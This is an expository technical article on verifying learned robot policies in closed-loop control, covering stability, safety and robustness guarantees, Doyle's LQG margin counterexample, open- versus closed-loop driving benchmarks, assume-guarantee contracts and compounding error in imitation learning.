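# Verification and robustness guarantees for learned robots in closed-loop control

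## Feedback loops, learned robots and what a guarantee is

A learned robot's behaviour comes, wholly or partly, from a function fitted to data instead of from rules written by an engineer. This function, called the policy, is usually a neural network. Verification is the attempt to prove that a robot will behave as required under its policy. Robustness analysis is the study of how much the robot, its sensors and its surroundings can change before that proof, or any other evidence of good behaviour, stops applying. Both draw on control theory, the study of systems that measure the results of their actions and correct them, and on formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

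A robot's mistakes can change its later inputs, a problem that many other uses of machine learning don't have. If a robot turns a few degrees too far, its camera records a different image, and its policy computes the next action from that image. A program that sorts photographs, by contrast, receives the same next photograph however it sorted the last one. A closed loop is an arrangement in which a controller's actions change the measurements on which its next actions depend. Reliability is a property of the whole loop, which consists of the policy and the plant. The plant is everything the policy acts on, including the robot's body, the objects it touches and its surroundings.

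### The loop in three equations

Take a mobile robot that drives up to a warehouse shelf and has to stop half a metre in front of it, where its arm can reach the goods. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Three equations describe the loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

o(t) = h(x(t), v(t))

u(t) = π(o(t))

The state x(t) contains everything about the plant that matters for predicting what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, the weight of its load, where the shelf stands and whether someone is crossing the aisle. The action u(t) is the command sent to the motors, and f is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. The disturbance w(t) represents outside influences that the policy does not choose, such as a push or a bump in the floor. The policy π receives only an observation o(t), here a camera image and some wheel readings, which the sensor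 function h produces from the state and a sensor error v(t), such as glare or a badly calibrated lens. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives nearly the same equations but adds the disturbance and the error at the end. The form above is more general, because a slippery floor scales a robot's motion rather than just adding to it. The equations also cover policies that use past observations if x(t) includes the policy's memory.

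A version with a single number is enough for most of what follows. Let x(t) be the distance in metres that the robot still has to drive to its stopping point, and let the policy command half of the distance it observes:

x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t) + w(t), o(t) = x(t) + v(t), u(t) = 0.5 · o(t)

With no disturbance and no sensor error, a robot that starts 2 metres away has 1 metre left after one step, then 0.5, then 0.25.

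An open-loop controller would compute the commands 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on in advance and play them back without measuring anything. If the wheels slip so that the robot covers only 90% of each commanded distance, the open-loop robot stops 20 centimetres short. With feedback, the same slip means that the remaining distance shrinks to 55% of its previous value at each step instead of 50%, and the robot still arrives without needing a model of the slip. *Physical AI* recommends open-loop control where the plant is very repeatable, where no measurement is available, or where the manoeuvre ends before a sensor could respond.

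### Where the view comes from

Feedback devices are much older than the general theory. In Watt's governor, two weights swing outward as the steam engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a history of the field, traces its founding to a 1943 paper in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow extended this idea from machines to animals and people. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener gave the example of picking up a pencil, which requires the nervous system to have continuous information about how far the hand still has to go. He also described how feedback fails. If the correction to a ship's rudder is too strong and arrives late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the steering gear swings until it breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth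 whether any human disorder looked like this. Purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, fit the description.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stressed that organism and environment form one system, which laboratory work tends to hide. In a study of spinal reflexes, the experimenter applies a stimulus and records the movement, but the movement cannot alter the stimulus. Engineers remove the feedback in the same way when they score a robot policy on recorded camera images. Ashby added that the border between organism and environment is partly a convention, since a mechanic's artificial arm can count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery. A robot's gripper can similarly count as part of the controller or part of the plant, and here it counts as plant.

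Randall Beer later expressed the idea in the mathematics of dynamical systems. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) models agent and environment as two coupled systems that are jointly responsible for what the agent does. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analysed a simulated agent with seven distance sensors and fourteen artificial neurons, which an evolutionary algorithm had shaped to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent moved back and forth under each object as it fell, so its own motion helped produce the sensor signals it used to tell circles from diamonds. Beer concluded that such behaviour cannot properly be credited to the network, the body or the environment alone.

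### How a robot gets its policy

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to match their actions on the recorded observations. Small mismatches can compound once the policy's own actions determine what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulation of it tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over a run.

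A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters and that one widely used model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Most of these models output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before the model processes a new image. They do this because the model computes only a few times a second, while the motors need commands tens of times a second. A chunk of 25 actions at 50 actions per second means half a second of open-loop control within the closed loop, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels half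 a metre based on an old image.

### Stability, safety, task success and robustness

People use the word "reliable" for at least four different properties, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

Stability means that a state that starts near its target stays near it. Asymptotic stability means that it also returns to the target. The standard tool for proving asymptotic stability is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the shelf robot without disturbances, V(x) = x² works, because x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) gives V(x(t+1)) = 0.25 · V(x(t)). This proves asymptotic stability for every starting distance without simulation. In harder systems, the decrease often holds only in some region around the target, and the proof then covers only that region.

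The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of a loop's response can increase before the loop becomes unstable. If the robot moves g times the commanded distance, where g = 1 is normal and g = 0.9 is the slip from before, then x(t+1) = (1 − 0.5g) · x(t). The distance shrinks as long as g is between 0 and 4, so the gain margin is 4. This margin applies only to a uniform strengthening of the response and does not cover delays or several changes at once.

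Safety means never entering a bad state. The shelf stands half a metre beyond the stopping point, so contact happens at x = −0.5. Raising the factor in the policy from 0.5 to 1.8 makes the remaining distance −0.8 times its old value at each step. The distance still shrinks, so the loop is still stable, but the first step takes the robot from x = 2 to x = −1.6, and it hits the shelf on the way. The stability proof is still correct, but the equation it covers doesn't include the shelf. Safety proofs need a different tool, often a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Ashby called a path "stable" if it never leaves a chosen region, which is close to what engineers now call safety, and this change in vocabulary causes some confusion.

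Task success means completing the task, such as standing within 2 centimetres of the stopping point after ten steps. A policy that drives 1% of the observed distance per step is stable and never touches the shelf, but after ten steps it still has 1.81 metres to go. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, can express safety and success as separate requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must *always* keep out of the conference room while it is busy and must *eventually* visit the break room. A recording of a collision shows that a robot has violated "never collide", but no finite recording can show that it has violated "eventually arrive", because it might still arrive later. Requirements for real machines therefore usually include a deadline.

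Robustness, unlike the other three, means that some property holds across a stated range of plants, disturbances or sensor errors, called the uncertainty set. Calling a robot robust means little without naming both the property and the range. For example, when the shelf robot starts from 2 metres, it remains stable for any g below 4 but avoids the shelf only for g below 2.5. It meets the ten-step deadline without a collision only for g between about 0.74 and 2.5, so it is late if its wheels lose 30% of their motion.

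Measurements on VLAs show that a model can have a high success rate without being robust. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in *VLA-GAUGE*. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks, scored 8.0% on the new tasks. Some of that gap reflects harder tasks, since the twelve models averaged 32.9% on the tasks meant to resemble their training. The perturbation tests isolate robustness better. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with disturbances from one category to 2.9 when the researchers combined disturbances from up to three.

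### Three loops at three speeds

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs et al., 2026) defines an embodied system as an autonomous system that forms a feedback loop with its environment through sensors and actuators. A learned robot is also an *adaptive* feedback system, because the results of its actions can change more than its next action.

The fastest loop corrects actions within milliseconds to seconds. Motor controllers hold the wheel speed, and the policy revises the command as the robot nears the shelf. A slower loop adjusts internal estimates within an episode. If the robot commands a move of 50 centimetres but covers only 45, it can estimate g at 0.9 and scale up later commands, which is the basic idea of adaptive control. In the slowest loop, developers collect data from deployed robots and retrain the policy over weeks. Kadam and Parsa describe one such method, RECAP, which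 learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and moments when an expert stepped in. On the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

Each of these is a closed loop that can fail in its own way. The slip estimate depends on how the robot has moved, and how it moves depends on the estimate, so the robot can't learn about its wheels while parked. Retraining data come from situations the old policy led the robot into. Ashby described a two-speed version of this, which he called ultrastability. In Di Paolo's (2006) account, a sensorimotor loop runs continuously, and a second loop changes the first loop's parameters whenever vital quantities leave their bounds.

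The middle loop is weak in many current VLAs. Kadam and Parsa report that most take only the present observation as input. A slip noticed at one step therefore has no influence on the next unless some other component keeps an estimate. The slow loop retrains the policy π, which produces a different function, so a proof about the original π does not cover the new policy.

### What a guarantee says

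A guarantee is a conditional statement: if these assumptions hold, then this property holds. For the shelf robot, assume that the camera's distance error never exceeds 2 centimetres and that disturbances never shift the robot by more than 1 centimetre per step. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5 · |x(t)| + 0.5 · 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.5 · |x(t)| + 0.02

Applying this repeatedly gives |x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t · |x(0)| + 0.04. If the robot starts 2 metres from its stopping point, it is within 6 centimetres of that point after seven steps and stays there, whatever combination of errors occurs within the bounds. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it does not depend on how likely any sequence of errors is.

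If someone wraps the shelf in reflective film, so that the camera overestimates every distance by 60 centimetres, the robot hits the shelf on the fifth step. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the camera's error is now false, so it no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid the shelf. Verified systems can fail in this way, so the list of assumptions is as important as the theorem.

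A probabilistic guarantee replaces hard bounds with an assumption about how often different conditions occur. If a warehouse runs 300 trials without a collision, and the trials are independent and drawn from the same conditions as later use, the operator can state with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision per run is below 1%. This requires no equation for the plant, so it works even for a VLA with billions of parameters. But the guarantee allows rare failures, and it no longer holds when conditions drift away from those of the trials. It is also easy to confuse with a robust-control bound, which limits how strongly disturbances affect a robot. *Physical AI* stresses that such a bound is not a probability of success in an arbitrary environment.

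Successful runs alone are weaker than either. In *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026) simulated a one-jointed arm under a controller with a learned model and found that it stayed within its torque and angle limits at all 200 steps of a four-second run. This result covers only one run, and the researchers list stability proofs for the learned parts as an open problem. Falsification, the deliberate search for a run that violates a requirement, is a more demanding test, but Manganaris and colleagues note that failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Beer's circle-catching agent is a small example of what tests can miss. It averaged 99.83% on the 24 starting positions that the evolutionary algorithm had used for scoring and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. For circles, Beer found two broad dips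 in performance between the tested positions.

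## Why reliable components can make an unreliable system

Testing a whole robot is slow and expensive, so engineers often test its parts separately. One team measures how accurately the perception module locates objects, another how well the planner chooses a path, and a third how closely the motors follow that path. In a closed loop, the assembled robot can perform poorly even if every part does well in its own test and is the best possible one of its kind.

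### The argument, premise by premise

Engineers score a component on a fixed set of inputs, so the score does not depend on what would have happened after the robot acted on the component's output. For a perception module, the score is the average error on recorded images. For a policy trained by imitation, it is the validation loss, which is the average gap between the policy's actions and a demonstrator's on recordings held back from training.

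In deployment, the system's actions affect its later inputs. A policy that drives the shelf robot too close must then work from close-up views that may be rare in the test set. The test score is an average over the situations in that set, but the robot's reliability depends on the situations its policy leads it into, which change whenever the policy changes.

Even on the right inputs, errors that earn the same score can affect the loop very differently. Suppose two cameras both misjudge the distance to the stopping point by exactly 5 centimetres at every step, so any average of the error sizes is the same for both. One camera's readings alternate between too long and too short, while the other's are always too long. With the alternating errors, the shelf robot ends up moving back and forth within 1.7 centimetres of its stopping point, which meets the 2-centimetre tolerance. With the constant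 error, it settles 5 centimetres too close to the shelf and fails.

The same thing happens with models of a plant. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through a textbook example by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray. Under a constant command, the output of the first plant climbs to 100 times the command with a time constant of one second. The second plant is identical except for two extra lags of 25 milliseconds each, and the two would be hard to distinguish from noisy measurements of their responses. Yet when a simple controller closes the loop, the first plant is stable and the second is unstable. The output of a third plant grows without bound under a constant command, unlike that of the other two, but inside the loop this plant behaves almost exactly like the first.

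Component scores therefore do not bound the reliability of the system, though they may still correlate with it. For robot arms, validation loss can be a poor predictor of success. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, robomimic, in which the version of a policy with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between validation loss and how often a real robot completed an insertion after a successful pick. Better scores may help predict success. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) examines action error computed only over the critical moments of a task, which improves the correlation with success.

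### Two optimal parts with almost no margin

The components in those experiments were imperfect, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the problem remains even when both components are mathematically optimal. Its entire abstract, "There are none," refers to guarantees that engineers hoped to find for a standard type of controller.

The plant has two states. Time now runs continuously, so the equations give rates of change:

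dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + g·u + w

o = x₁ + v

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller measures only x₁, with random noise v of intensity 1, and a random disturbance w of intensity σ pushes both states at once. As with the shelf robot, g scales the command u and is normally 1. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where the weight q sets how heavily deviations count relative to control effort. Engineers call this a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, after its linear plant, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

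The standard solution has two modules. The regulator computes the best command for a controller that has the exact state:

u = −f·(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here f is a number, not the plant's rule from the previous section. The other module, a Kalman filter, estimates the state that the regulator needs. It runs a copy of the plant's equations with g = 1 and corrects both estimated states by d times the gap between the measured and predicted x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). According to the separation principle, set out in *no gain margins lqg* (2017), designing the two modules separately and feeding the estimate into the regulator gives the optimal controller for the whole problem. When g = 1, no other controller using the same measurements, modular or not, has a lower expected cost on this plant.

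When the regulator acts alone, with exact knowledge of both states, deviations die out if all roots of the loop's characteristic polynomial have negative real parts. Here the polynomial is s² + (fg − 2)·s + 1, so the loop is stable whenever g is greater than 2/f. For q = 1, f is about 4.24, so g must exceed about 0.47. The loop therefore stays stable even if the plant loses half of its response to commands or responds a thousand times too strongly. Molander and Willems trace this tolerance to an inequality of Rudolf Kalman's, which gives regulators of this kind an unlimited upper gain margin and lets them tolerate a 50% reduction in gain.

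The estimator alone is also sound. With a correct model, its error dynamics have the characteristic polynomial s² + (d − 2)·s + 1, and since d is always at least 4, the error decays to zero.

Connecting the two produces a polynomial of degree four. Its constant term is

1 + (1 − g)·d·f

If this term is negative, the polynomial has a positive root and some deviation grows without bound. Stability therefore requires g to stay below 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1, df is about 17.9 and the upper limit on g is about 1.056, so a gain increase of about 5.6% destabilises the loop. At g = 1.1, deviations eventually double about every 7.6 units of time. The complete stability test also gives a lower limit on g of about 0.92.

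Choosing other weights cannot raise the upper gain margin above 6.25%, because f and d are never below 4, and the margin shrinks as q or σ grows. *no gain margins lqg* gives the case d = f = 10,000, in which a gain increase of one part in a million makes the loop unstable.

The cause is that commands affect the estimation error when the model is inexact. Each command u adds (g − 1)·u to the rate at which the error in the estimate of x₂ changes. This term is zero when the model is exact (g = 1). Otherwise, the regulator computes its next command from a worse estimate, and that command adds to the error in turn. Testing the regulator with exact states or the estimator with a correct model cannot reveal this feedback.

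The combination is optimal for the assumed model, so a badly designed module or a poor division of labour does not explain its thin margin. The example proves that optimality on the nominal model and good margins of the parts do not guarantee a margin for the whole, but it does not prove that such combinations usually have thin margins. An engineer can calculate the margin of any particular linear loop, as Doyle advised designers to do. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) notes that the counterexample led to considerable research. One remedy is to design the estimator for a fictitious disturbance that enters only where the command does, although the estimator is then no longer optimal for the real noise. If this disturbance has an intensity of one million, the loop is stable for any g between about 0.52 and 6.05.

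### Evidence from driving

Many autonomous driving models have both open-loop and closed-loop scores, which can be compared directly. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and a program grades the path. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the model's decisions, so those decisions affect the situations it faces next.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 driving models on two benchmarks. NAVSIM grades a single four-second path, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever path the model proposes. Bench2Drive has the model drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react. Eight of the 15 models had complete results on both benchmarks.

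The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the proposed path and the recorded driver's path. Across seven models, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was −0.36, which was not distinguishable from zero. A perfect predictor would reach −1. UniAD, an influential model, had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score.

NAVSIM's overall score tracked the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight models and only 3 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. It multiplies marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of marks for progress, comfort and time to collision. A carefully designed open-loop score can therefore be informative. Wang and colleagues also cite a result from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow a regular mathematical relationship within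 one family of models, though that relationship does not hold between families.

Two of the three wrongly ordered pairs involve a model called SafeDrive:

| Model | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

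SafeDrive scored higher than the other two models on all four open-loop metrics but performed worse than both in closed-loop driving. The comfort scores were all 99.9 or higher. No formula that rewards higher open-loop scores can correctly rank these three models by how well they drove.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises when a car drives too slowly or runs out of time. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than either rival and, as the researchers describe them, the scoring rules used here count slow driving separately from the driving score. Chance may also explain part of the drop, since the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and the gaps here are 7 and 9 points. With only eight models, the correlation of 0.90 is also imprecise.

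The general reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree are better established than the reason they disagree in this case. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists four. First, open-loop tests put the model in situations that an expert driver reached, while closed-loop tests put it in situations that its own driving produces. Second, open-loop measures often give a sensible path a lower score because it differs from the recorded one. Third, they usually leave out the reactions of other road users and the consequences of breaking a rule. Fourth, closed-loop results also depend on the controller that carries out the path, the simulator's physics and random events, all of which may be missing from the recordings.

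Small differences can also accumulate over a journey. In Wang and colleagues' example, a car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of the progress score. Over a whole route, the same habit can make it miss a green light, fall behind schedule and eventually run out of time. Averages hide differences in quality too. Two paths can lie equally far from an expert's even if one is smooth and the other includes needless hard braking (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

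More detailed tests of individual skills also predict driving performance only moderately. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on questions about perception, memory and prediction in traffic scenes, then had the same models drive in simulation. The rank correlations between these skills and driving ranged from about 0.42 to 0.66. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 ranked 14th on the questions and 7th at driving.

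Closed-loop benchmarks also have flaws. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The benchmark checks comfort in one-second segments, so a stuck car keeps adding comfortable segments. Correcting the calculation and scoring comfort by distance driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

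*Comfortably Stuck* also found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaced the model's own steering with steering towards the next point on the route. On a set of ten routes, UniAD scored 53.42 with this help and 19.76 without it, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. The score of another model, VAD, hardly changed. A trivial program that ignored all sensors, drove at five metres per second and steered towards the next route point scored 48.57. UniAD's apparent reliability therefore came largely from another component in the loop, the controller. Correcting for this help would not change the ranking of the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared, because UniAD was already last, but *Comfortably Stuck* did not examine six of the other seven.

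### When composition is sound

Modules have advantages, and control theory gives a precise argument for separating estimation from control. Under the assumptions of the separation principle, this split does not reduce expected performance. When the model is exact, the combined loop is also stable whenever both parts are. However, the assumptions are demanding: a known linear plant, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Without them, a good controller may need to move the robot to improve its state estimate, for example by leaning a camera around an obstacle, and a regulator designed for perfect information does not take this need into account.

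A more general approach gives each component a contract. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as a pair of temporal-logic formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how engineers verify each component against its own contract and check separately that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others. This avoids having to model the complete system faithfully, which is generally too complex to build and verify as one model.

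For the shelf robot, the contracts could be these:

- Camera: if the robot is within 3 metres of its stopping point, the distance error is at most 2 centimetres.
- Controller: if the distance error is at most 2 centimetres and disturbances shift the robot by at most 1 centimetre per step, the next distance is at most half the present one plus 2 centimetres.

The camera is accurate only where the controller keeps the robot, and the controller needs an accurate camera to keep it there. Reasoning about this circular dependence is sound if it proceeds one time step at a time from a known starting condition. If the robot starts within 3 metres, the camera is accurate at the first step, so the controller brings the robot within 1.52 metres, where the camera is accurate again. The same argument covers every later step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*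 (2025) develops a formal version, in which a component may rely on its assumption at all times and must meet its guarantee at all times. The argument fails without a starting condition. For example, if a camera is accurate only when the robot moves slowly, and a controller moves the robot slowly only when the camera is accurate, both can fail together without either violating its contract.

In these terms, the two-state example fails because of an unmet assumption. The regulator's large margin holds if it receives the exact state, but the estimator's contract did not guarantee the exact state when its value of g was wrong. A contract that bounded the estimation error over a range of g would have revealed the mismatch. Control theory has several conditions of this kind, including the small-gain theorem, which limits how much the parts of a loop may amplify signals between them. JuliaControl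 describes another, based on a distance between plants called the ν-gap, which runs from 0 to 1. If a controller has a given margin (measured on a matching scale) with one plant, it also stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the first is no larger than that margin. In the textbook example, the two plants that looked alike outside the loop are 0.89 apart, while the two that behaved alike inside it are 0.02 apart.

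Contracts can also be probabilistic. If the camera and the controller each break their contract in at most 1% of runs, both contracts hold in at least 98% of runs, even if the failures are related. But both percentages must refer to runs of the assembled robot. A 1% failure rate on recorded images doesn't meet this requirement, because those images come from different situations from those the robot meets in its own runs. A trustworthy bound on perception error is also hard to obtain.

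Both sides of an interface must also interpret the data passing between them in the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that contracts are not enough when an interface fails to preserve meaning. Bench2Drive contains two examples, both involving numbers in the right format. Its comfort check compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, an error by a factor of about 57. It also gave UniAD target points at a median distance of 64.6 metres, although those in the training data were about 5 metres ahead. After removing the steering help, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues moved the target points closer, and UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

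Where contracts hold, they make a robot easier to maintain. If the shelf robot hits the shelf, an engineer can check the logs to find which contract failed. If the company buys a new camera that meets the old contract, the proof about the controller still applies. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that joint training, by contrast, makes it difficult to locate the source of a failure.

### What end-to-end training changes

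End-to-end training adjusts the whole chain from sensor readings to actions for one objective. The argument for it is that the interfaces between components have weaknesses. Guan and colleagues explain that a perception module may score well on a measure that has little to do with planning, and that the summary it passes on may omit information the planner needs. Joint training can direct effort to the perception errors that affect the final action, which remedies one part of the problem.

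Training a policy end to end doesn't remove the mismatch between the training score and closed-loop performance. According to Yang and colleagues, end-to-end driving models largely learn by imitating recorded experts, so their training is still open-loop. Engineers then score the whole policy on a fixed set of inputs, as they would a single component. Further training on situations the policy itself reaches addresses the mismatch more directly. End-to-end training also leaves some interfaces in place, since a vision-language-action (VLA) model sends its action chunks to motor controllers, and most end-to-end driving models send their paths to a steering controller.

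Training the whole loop end to end does not create a margin by itself either. In Doyle's example, the two modules together already form the best controller for the assumed plant. A neural network trained end to end in a perfect simulation of that plant, with the same cost function and g fixed at 1, would at best learn the same behaviour and have the same 5.6% margin. The weakness would be harder to find, because the network might not contain a recognisable estimator or regulator. To get a larger margin, engineers would have to vary g during training or impose the margin as a requirement, and they can do either with a modular design too.

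The problem is easier to see in an end-to-end trained system when engineers can still inspect its parts. UniAD was trained as a whole for planning but still produces separate perception and prediction outputs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that these outputs were good but that the planner made little use of them, which may explain why the model drove so poorly in closed-loop control.

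## How small errors grow in policies learned by imitation

A policy trained by imitation never matches its demonstrator exactly, even in situations that the demonstrations covered. The cost of these mismatches depends on how the loop treats them. Let e(t) be a robot's deviation from the path its demonstrator would have taken, and suppose the policy's inaccuracy adds 0.01 to it at every step:

e(t+1) = 1.1 · e(t) + 0.01, e(0) = 0

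If a policy's mistake adds 0.01 to the robot's deviation at each step, and the loop also multiplies the existing deviation by 1.1, the deviation grows from zero to about 11.6 after 50 steps. Researchers call this growth compounding error. If feedback lowers the factor from 1.1 to 0.8, the deviation never exceeds 0.05, even though the policy makes the same mistake at each step. A validation loss measures this mistake but not the factor that multiplies the deviation.

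### Counting mistakes

Early analyses treated each action as either right or wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a policy that picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator encountered. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake at any of the T steps can spoil all the steps after it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the policy would make an average of 0.05 mistakes per run if mistakes had no after-effects. If the first mistake makes every later action wrong too, the average rises to about 1.25, which is within the bound of 2.5.

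Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with a policy trained on an expert's demonstrations. This policy then controls the robot, and the expert names the correct action for each situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats.

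After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the learned policies has an extra cost of at most about u·T·ε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here ε is the error of the best available policy in the situations that the learned policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If a mistake is irreparable, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger also needs an expert who can judge the right action in situations that the expert did not steer into, and a robot that can make mistakes during training without serious harm.

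### Why a stable plant is not enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that with a suitable training loss, imitation without further help from the expert may do no worse on longer tasks. But this result and the quadratic bound both require the policy to reproduce the expert's exact action with high probability. That is realistic for choosing a chess move or the next word, but motor commands are real numbers. If the expert commands 0.5 metres and the policy commands 0.501, that counts as a mistake. The policy will make such mistakes at practically every step, so ε is about 1 and the bound is useless.

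Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. In their setting, the learner receives n noise-free recordings of an expert whose action is a fixed, smooth function of the state. The learner observes the full state but is not given the plant's rule f, and it cannot try actions or query the expert.

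They also assumed a very strong form of stability, called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take two runs of the same plant with different starting states and different actions. The property means that the effect of the different starts fades exponentially, and so does the effect of each difference in actions. In symbols, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C · ρ^t · ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C · Σ ρ^(t−k) · ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

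where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to t. The constant C allows some temporary growth, and ρ sets the rate of decay. If both runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than δ, the gap stays below C·δ/(1 − ρ). With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, this is the limit of 0.05 from the opening example.

A plant can have this property by itself (in open loop) or together with a policy (in closed loop). The shelf robot has it only in closed loop. If two shelf robots start 10 centimetres apart and play back the same commands, they stay 10 centimetres apart, but under the policy the gap halves at every step.

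Simchowitz and colleagues assumed that the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert, yet they constructed a family of problems in which simple policies fail. They call a policy simple if its action is a smooth function of the present state, possibly with added noise that does not depend on the state. In this family, a learner can reduce the error on the expert's states to a small ε_n, which shrinks as the number of recordings n grows. But for any algorithm that returns simple policies, the error in execution is at least a constant times 1.05^T · ε_n on at least one problem in the family, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. For T = 100, the factor 1.05^T is about 130. The result also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and rewards, because it restricts only the kind of policy, not the training method.

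The core of the proof is a pair of plants with two states each. With one choice of the proof's free parameter, they are:

Plant A: x₁ becomes 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

Plant B: x₁ becomes −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both plants are stable without control. The expert for plant A chooses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. The expert for plant B chooses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. In either case, x₁ goes to zero in one step and x₂ shrinks to a fifth of its value. If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, then x₁ stays at zero, both experts choose u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, and the recordings from the two plants are identical.

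The learner can copy the response to x₂, but it has to guess the response to x₁. If it chooses u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.6x₂, each step multiplies any deviation in x₁ by 1.4 + a in plant A and by a − 0.9 in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, enlarges the deviation by 15% per step in both plants, or about a thousandfold over 50 steps.

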